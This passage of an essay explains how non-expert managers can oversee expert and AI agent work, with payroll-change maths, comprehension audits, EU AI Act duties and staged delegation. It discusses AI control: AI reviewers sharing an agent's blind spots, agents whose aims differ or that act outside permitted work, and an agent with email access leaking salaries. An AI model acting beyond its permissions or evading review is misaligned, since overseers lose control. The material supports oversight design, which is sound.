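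The NIH reviewers had reasons for favouritism that these reviewers lacked. They knew who the applicants were, they discussed the applications with one another, and their own areas stood to gain. So a specialist may be harder on familiar work when judging it anonymously but favour it when sitting on a committee.

The difference matters to a supervisor who compares scores from different experts. Suppose the museum can afford one conservation project, and the director asks a bronze specialist and a textile specialist to score two proposals, one from each field. The bronze specialist gives the bronze project 6 and the textile project 7, while the textile specialist gives the textile project 6 and the bronze project 7. The projects have the same average, and each expert has scored the one in their own field a point lower. If the director had asked only one expert, she might have wrongly concluded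 that the project outside that expert's field was better. If each expert had scored only the project in their own field, both projects would have received a 6, but one strict specialist could easily have tipped the result.

The same thing could happen to the director as she learns. After a course on timber floors, she may start finding fault with every timber report and still pass every steel one, although the engineers who wrote both kinds are equally good.

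Reviewers of all kinds also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, those that combined subject terms in ways no earlier publication had. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. But if specialists do misjudge them, more knowledge of the existing field won't necessarily help a supervisor recognise an original idea.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

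A more realistic aim for a supervisor may be what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), call interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a subject as its specialists do without being able to do the work. They think people acquire it through long conversation with specialists. Reading isn't enough, because specialists leave some of what they know unwritten, such as which published results nobody in the field believes.

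Collins and Evans use an imitation game, based on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, to test whether an outsider can discuss a field as its members do. A member of a group puts written questions to two hidden people, another member and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. Collins, who had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, played the pretender himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine other physicists compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell who was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

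In other games, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and people without perfect pitch (the ability to name a note on hearing it) pretended to have it. Judges struggled to identify the colour-blind people but usually caught those without perfect pitch. Collins and his colleagues attribute the difference to experience of the language. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colours all their lives, whereas few people hear much conversation about perfect pitch.

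A director with interactional expertise in engineering could follow an argument between two engineers and know which objections other engineers take seriously. She might also be able to tell whether fifty people who agree reached their view independently or copied it from others, which Levy thought a novice could not do. She would resemble Aristotle's third kind of doctor, who has a general education in medicine but doesn't practise it.

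But the imitation game tests whether someone can talk like a specialist, and nobody in it has to judge whether a piece of work is sound. Passing is probably better evidence about Collins than about a language model, because he could only learn to talk like a physicist by spending years with people who corrected him. Still, nobody has shown that people who pass are good at finding errors.

Interactional expertise also takes a long time to acquire. Collins didn't have to learn to build a detector, but he had to spend years among people who could. The director could aim to learn much less by concentrating on one kind of decision. If she spent a few days with engineers as they inspected old timber floors, she might learn to ask where the figure for the timber's strength came from, whether anyone had looked at the ends of the joists, and how long the load would stay in place. She still couldn't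 do the calculation, but she would notice if a report left out one of these questions.

The supervisor should test whether the course has made her a better judge, because a little theory can also make people confident in wrong judgments. Before the course, she could assess 40 old reports that an engineer has already checked, 20 of them faulty. Afterward, she could assess another 40 of similar difficulty, with the same number faulty. If she spots 6 of the faulty reports before the course and 13 after it, she has probably learned something, as long as she doesn't also reject many more of the sound ones.

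### Losing a skill by not using it

Supervisors who already know the work can forget how to do it. The risk is greatest when an AI system does most of the work, because the supervisor gets little practice at the task she is supposed to check.

Budzyń and colleagues measured such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks on the doctor's screen any polyps it detects, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, the most important kind of polyp, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The plausible range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

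The result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the period was short. But the study compares two periods at the same clinics, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in between. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost the ability to see polyps or had grown used to waiting for the system to point them out, which might be easier to reverse.

People who learn a subject with AI may never acquire the skill. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on software developers learning an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence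 of cause than the colonoscopy study, though they don't test whether people lose skills they already have.

If the director studies floors by asking an agent to explain each report, she may therefore have good explanations but little ability to judge the next report. She would probably learn more by writing down what she thinks is wrong with a report before looking at anyone else's answer. Similarly, an engineer who has started using an agent can keep in practice by doing, say, every tenth calculation himself.

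### Testing whether people still understand the work

Companies that develop AI face this problem on a large scale, because their models now write most of their code. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026. The company defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the result.

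A proposal from October 2026 calls for independent auditors to test whether anyone at an AI company understands its research. In a comprehension audit, the auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it in detail. At short notice, they then call in the researchers responsible for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to the oral examination for a doctorate. The researchers have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the project. They may use an AI assistant to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

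The required depth depends on the subject. The researchers need a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behavior and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that. No single person has to know everything, but for each important question at least one person must have a good answer.

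The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. If it fails, the company has to hold back every release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, such as withdrawing existing releases. Individuals aren't supposed to suffer for a bad result, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cheat.

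Auditors can check only a sample of a team's projects. If the team doesn't understand a quarter of its projects, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If it doesn't understand one project in 20, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. One failure doesn't show that the problem is widespread, because even when a team doesn't understand only one project in 20, 17 audits will find at least one failure 58 per cent of the time. Bodkin and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to look more closely.

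An analysis of contributions to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations tested whether human attention is declining. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 per cent. Over the same period, the number of comments that human reviewers made per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level for contributions with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Reviewers may not be working less, because the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code would lower the rate to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. But each line would still get much less attention.

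No AI company has yet tried comprehension audits, and the grading standards are untested. Bodkin and colleagues discuss several ways the audits could fail. For example, researchers might cram before the meeting, or auditors might go easy on a company that pays them. A team can also understand its work and still be wrong about it, as human researchers often were before they had AI.

The audits also need experts. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to have specialist qualifications in the subject and to spend long enough at the company to learn how it works. A non-expert executive could read the grade and act on it, but she couldn't conduct the meeting. She is in the same position as the museum director reading an engineer's licence, except that the auditors have examined the engineer's understanding of this particular job.

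If the engineer used an AI agent to write the eleven pages, the museum director can pay a second engineer to question him about them for an hour without the agent. She doesn't need to follow the conversation. If the first engineer can't explain where the figure for the timber's strength came from, the second will notice and can tell her that the signature gives her less reason to trust the report than she thought.

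### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires competent human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

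Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

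In discussing Article 14, Bodkin and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't specify clearly how much an overseer has to understand. A company could send its staff on a one-day course and claim they are competent, and a regulator might struggle to disprove it.

An agent that assesses a museum's floors probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but one that shortlists candidates for a bronze conservator job would be. If the museum were in the EU, the director would have to find someone competent to oversee the shortlisting agent, and she may know as little about conservation as she does about engineering. An experienced conservator could help her test an overseer with planted mistakes, such as strong applications made to look as if the agent had rejected them.

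## Deciding how much to delegate

A supervisor can use track records, random samples and planted mistakes to estimate competence, and might find that an agent gets 92 per cent of its work right. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely somebody is to catch it.

Suppose the museum's finance manager, who can't program, wants an AI agent to make changes to the payroll system. A correct change is worth £1,000 to the museum. An error costs £9,000 in wrong wages, corrections and penalties if nobody catches it, but nothing further if somebody catches it in time, because the manager discards the change.

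### What a check is worth

If the agent is right with probability p and nobody checks its work, each change is worth on average

1,000p − 9,000(1 − p)

pounds. This is positive only when p is above 90 per cent. At 92 per cent, the manager gains £920 from correct changes and loses £720 to errors, so each change is worth £200.

She could pay a programmer £200 to check each change. If he catches 70 per cent of errors, the loss falls from £720 to £216, and each change is worth £920 − £216 − £200 = £504. If he catches only 20 per cent, each change is worth £144, so she would do better without him. Hiring him is worthwhile only if he catches more than 200/720 of the errors, or about 28 per cent.

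She can estimate roughly what share of errors he catches by planting some, and a rough estimate may be enough. If the true share could be anywhere from a half to nine tenths, the check adds between £160 and £448 to the value of each change, so she should pay for it.

The check matters most when the agent is mediocre.

| Agent's reliability | Value of a change, unchecked | Value with a £200 check that catches 70% of errors |
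|---|---|---|
| 75% | −£1,500 | −£125 |
| 85% | −£500 | £245 |
| 92% | £200 | £504 |
| 99% | £900 | £763 |

With the check, delegation becomes worthwhile at about 78 per cent reliability instead of 90. Above about 97 per cent, the check is not worth doing.

These figures assume that the programmer never rejects a correct change. If he rejects one in ten, the value at 92 per cent reliability falls from £504 to £412, and if he rejects a third, the check is no longer worth having. The manager is unlikely to notice this loss, because nobody sees what a discarded change would have done, but she can have someone else examine a sample of the rejected changes. A manager who refuses to use the agent at all gives up £504 a change, and that loss won't appear in her accounts either.

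### When the estimate is uncertain

Suppose the manager doesn't know that the agent is 92 per cent reliable, and thinks it is equally likely to be right 99 per cent or 85 per cent of the time. The average is still 92 per cent, so one unchecked change is still worth £200 to her. If she knew which agent she had, she would stop checking the better one and earn £900 a change, or keep checking the worse one and earn £245. That averages about £572, compared with £504 if she checks everything, so knowing which agent she has is worth about £6,850 over 100 changes.

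The programmer can get much of this knowledge from her checks. She would find an error in about one change in ten from the worse agent and one in 140 from the better one. By the arithmetic used for track records, she would reach odds of 20 to 1 on which agent she has after an average of about 36 checked changes if it is the better one, and about 16 if it is the worse one. Once she stops checking, she no longer learns whether the agent has got worse.

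A second check adds less than the first. If another programmer also catches 70 per cent of errors, independently of the first, together they catch 91 per cent. The extra 21 points save £151 a change, which doesn't cover a second £200 fee. An AI reviewer may be cheap enough to be worth adding, but it will save less if it tends to miss the same errors as the programmer. If it catches only one in five of the errors the programmer missed, it saves £43 a change.

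Relying on an AI reviewer alone is riskier. It might catch 70 per cent of the errors that a programmer planted but only 20 per cent of the agent's own, because both models get the same payroll rule wrong. The manager would then value each change at £504 when it was worth £144. She should therefore measure the reviewer on real errors as well as planted ones.

Errors can also be correlated across changes. If the agent makes 100 unchecked changes at 92 per cent reliability, the manager gains £20,000 on average. If the errors are independent, she has only about one chance in 200 of losing more than £50,000. If instead all 100 changes depend on one reading of the overtime rules, which the agent has an 8 per cent chance of having misread, her average gain is still £20,000, but she has an 8 per cent chance of losing £900,000. She can reduce this risk by letting the first few changes run for a month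 before she approves the rest.

### Work that is hard to check or undo

The reliability an agent needs depends heavily on the damage an error can do. If an undetected error costs L pounds, unchecked delegation breaks even at a reliability of L/(1,000 + L). The last column below shows how many changes in a row the agent must get right before the manager can be 95 per cent confident that it is that reliable.

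| Cost of an undetected error | Reliability needed to break even | Correct changes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 50% | 5 |
| £9,000 | 90% | 29 |
| £99,000 | 99% | 299 |
| £999,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

A museum that makes 40 changes a month would need more than six years to fill the last row, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. Limiting the damage is often easier. If the museum sends out draft payslips two days early and can cancel payments until payday, staff will report many errors before anyone is paid. If that reduces the average cost of an error to £1,000, an agent that is right only half the time breaks even.

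*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven features of a task that should affect how someone delegates it, including its complexity, its duration and how far success is a matter of taste. Two of them correspond closely to the payroll figures. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to tell whether the result is right, so it determines what a check costs and how much the check catches. Reversibility is how far the effects can be undone, which determines much of the £9,000. For example, someone can undo drafting an email but not sending it.

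A task can be easy to check but hard to reverse, or the other way round. The manager can easily check a list of bank payments against the payslips, but she may not be able to recover the money once it has gone, so she should check the list before the payments go out. A new formula for pension contributions is hard for her to check, but the museum can correct it until someone pays the contributions, which gives her some time to find a pensions specialist.

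For work that is hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition". The supervisor keeps dividing a task until she can verify the result of each part, and delegates only those parts. "Modernise the payroll" is too vague to check, but the supervisor could ask for a new overtime calculation that reproduces 30 old payslips. The method's weakness is that it can miss errors in how the parts work together. For instance, the overtime and pension calculations might each pass their tests even though the system calculates the pension before adding the overtime. The supervisor also needs to test complete payslips.

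### Approving what one cannot assess

The manager could insist on approving every change to the payroll system before it goes live, but the right to decide might not give her effective control over the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control real authority.

In their economic model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are worth doing. Some projects would be disastrous, so a boss who has learned nothing won't pick one herself. If she does find out, she chooses her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Because αB is better than nothing, she approves whatever he proposes. If she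 finds out with probability E and he does with probability e, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

minus the cost of her own effort. Suppose B is £1,000, α is 0.6, and she finds out 20 per cent of the time and he 90 per cent. The formula gives £632. She has the right to decide every time, but she makes the choice in 20 per cent of cases and he makes it in 72 per cent. (In the other 8 per cent, neither knows enough to act.)

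Learning more about the work doesn't always help her, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. If she learns enough to identify a good project half the time, but his rate of finding them falls to 40 per cent, she can expect only £620 before subtracting the cost of learning. An AI agent probably won't lose interest when overruled, so this reason for leaving subordinates alone applies mainly to people.

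The payroll manager is in a worse position than the boss in the basic model, whose subordinate never proposes anything that would cost her money. The agent's changes can cost the museum £9,000. If the manager can't read them, she should approve them all when the agent is 92 per cent reliable and reject them all when it is 88 per cent reliable. Either way, her decision doesn't depend on the particular change, so her approval adds no protection.

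In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe how an uninformed boss can regain some control when some proposals would harm her. She can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful projects. The manager could require a trial run on last month's payroll, with a list of everyone whose pay would change. She can't read the code, but she knows that a new overtime rule shouldn't change the pay of staff who never work overtime.

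Bosses also lose real authority when they are short of time. In the model, a boss with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and one who must decide urgently investigates only briefly or not at all. A manager who receives 30 changes on the day before payday will probably approve them without reading them.

In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without asking. The boss can stop him later, but doing so has drawbacks for her, so she intervenes only when letting his choice stand would be worse. This suits payroll changes that the museum can easily reverse, as long as somebody checks the results soon enough.

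### When the agent's aims may differ too

A supervisor may be unsure of both an agent's goals and its competence. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case mathematically and finds that it matters a great deal whether she delegates all decisions or only certain ones.

If an agent shares a supervisor's aims, she should let it make every possible decision only if she totally trusts its beliefs. That is, whenever she learns that the agent expects a bet to pay at least some amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If their aims may differ, she needs a stricter condition: the agent must share every preference between two actions that she would have after learning its beliefs and aims. Hardly any supervisor could honestly say this of an agent or an employee.

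Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and has to accept or refuse a bet on it. Her adviser says "60 per cent" whenever it is going to rain and "40 per cent" whenever it isn't. He is badly underconfident, and if she knew he had said 60, she would accept bets that he would refuse. But whatever the odds, she will do at least as well on average by letting him choose as by choosing without his information.

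Competence can also outweigh a difference in aims. Suppose the manager's loyal cousin would make the payroll changes for free and get 88 per cent of them right. The mistakes would cost the museum an average of £200 a change. A contractor who gets 97 per cent right but adds £300 of unnecessary work to every bill would still leave the museum £400 better off.

Herrmann and colleagues compare such options with a score that counts both good opportunities wrongly rejected and bad ones wrongly accepted. They also consider an agent's "reach", meaning the decisions it has the opportunity to make. In one example, Alice faces three gambles, and Bob faces the same three and two better ones. Alice and Bob use the same rule to decide which to accept, but the average gamble is worth 0.67 to her and 1.9 to him. He could therefore charge her 1.2 a gamble and she would still gain by delegating. Greater reach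 can also do harm. A payroll agent given access to email so it can chase missing timesheets could also send everyone's salary to the whole staff.

Another example from Herrmann and colleagues doesn't work. A box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, with equal chances. For $50, Bob will learn one amount that isn't in the box and decide for Alice whether to open it. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him. But the best strategy is to open the box only when Bob learns that it doesn't contain −$400, and that earns about $29 on average, less than his fee.

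This mistake doesn't affect the theorems, but they assume that supervisor and agent both have exact probabilities and always choose the action with the highest expected value. Language models often don't behave so consistently. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if unlimited delegation is hard to justify with such consistent agents, it must be harder to justify with real ones. That seems right, and it is a reason for the manager to define the agent's job narrowly. She then has to estimate how often it gets overtime changes right, but not what it would do with the museum's investments.

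### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Agents can produce work much faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

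The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. But the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a reviewing person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

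People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the total grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving more of them without comment.

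He and his colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly fallen. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures are crude and can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code. The measure of success it chose showed that output had doubled, but not who was checking that output.

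Other evidence on how much people still review is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, pull requests with traces of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when they weighted the figures by contributor. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing volume of code can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews, although developers also said that AI review improved quality and speed. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

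Whether unreviewed output is worth having depends on how reliable it is. Suppose the payroll programmer has time to check 40 changes a month and the agent is 88 per cent reliable. Each checked change is worth £356, so the museum gains £14,240 a month. If the agent triples its output and the other 80 changes go live unchecked, each of those loses £200 on average, and the museum loses £1,760 over the month. A manager who counted finished changes would think the month had gone three times as well. She should limit the agent to 40 changes a month until she has more review time or a better agent.

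A supervisor with several reviewers also has to decide who checks what. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, concludes from an economic model that the best supervisors should oversee the best agents. In the model, agents work harder for larger rewards but dislike uncertain ones. Better supervisors measure performance more accurately, which makes strong rewards cheaper to offer. This helps most when the agents are productive. Ray also finds that teams should be smaller when performance is harder to measure or supervision costs more. In one version of the model, doubling the measurement error cuts the best team size to a quarter of what it was.

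The payroll figures support the opposite of Ray's pairing, because they are based on the errors a reviewer catches, and weaker agents make more errors to catch. Suppose one agent is 92 per cent reliable and another 84 per cent, and one reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors and another 20 per cent. Assigning the better reviewer to the better agent, as Ray does, saves £792 for each pair of changes, while assigning him to the weaker agent saves £1,152. Ray's pairing is better if the better agent does riskier work. If that agent's errors cost £27,000 each, his pairing saves £1,800 and the other saves £1,440. The manager should therefore assign her best reviewer wherever uncaught errors would cost the most in total.

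### Widening an agent's job in stages

The manager can start by delegating work where errors do little harm, and give the agent more freedom when its record justifies it. The thresholds below are based on the payroll figures, assuming that the programmer catches 70 per cent of errors and that the work stays about equally difficult.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who checks | When it moves up |
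|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make changes to a copy of the payroll | The programmer checks every change, and the manager compares payslips | After 19 changes in a row with no error found |
| 2 | Prepare real changes, which go live after the check | The programmer checks every change | After 134 in a row with no error found |
| 3 | Make familiar, reversible changes without asking | The programmer checks one in five, chosen at random | It stays at this stage |

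After 19 clean changes, she can be 95 per cent confident that the agent is more than 78 per cent reliable, the point at which delegating with a check becomes worthwhile. After 134, she can be equally confident that its reliability is above about 97 per cent, the point at which checking every change stops being worthwhile. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable would pass the second test at the first attempt only about 39 per cent of the time. She can allow one error in that test if she extends the run to 212 changes.

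The agent does not send payments, delete records or change its own permissions at any stage, because a good record on small changes is weak evidence that it would handle these actions well.

She should also decide in advance when to take work back. One suitable rule is to return the agent to stage 2 if the programmer finds errors in two of the last 50 changes he sampled. A given set of 50 has about a 10 per cent chance of triggering this rule if the agent is still 98.5 per cent reliable, and about an 87 per cent chance if its reliability has fallen to 90 per cent. But at 40 changes a month, the programmer needs more than six months to sample 50, so she also needs warning signs that appear sooner.

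Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a supervisor should reconsider after events such as a failed check on intermediate work, overspending, or a security alert. For the payroll, the agent should return to stage 2 after a single error that the museum can't reverse, any action outside its permitted work, or a monthly total that nobody can explain. If the developer replaces the model, the agent should return to stage 1.

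He and his colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, and to track the code people no longer look at. A written rule is harder to relax when the manager is busy and the agent has been doing well. She also needs someone who can do the payroll work by hand while the agent's job is narrower, or she will be tempted to ignore a sign that it should be narrowed.
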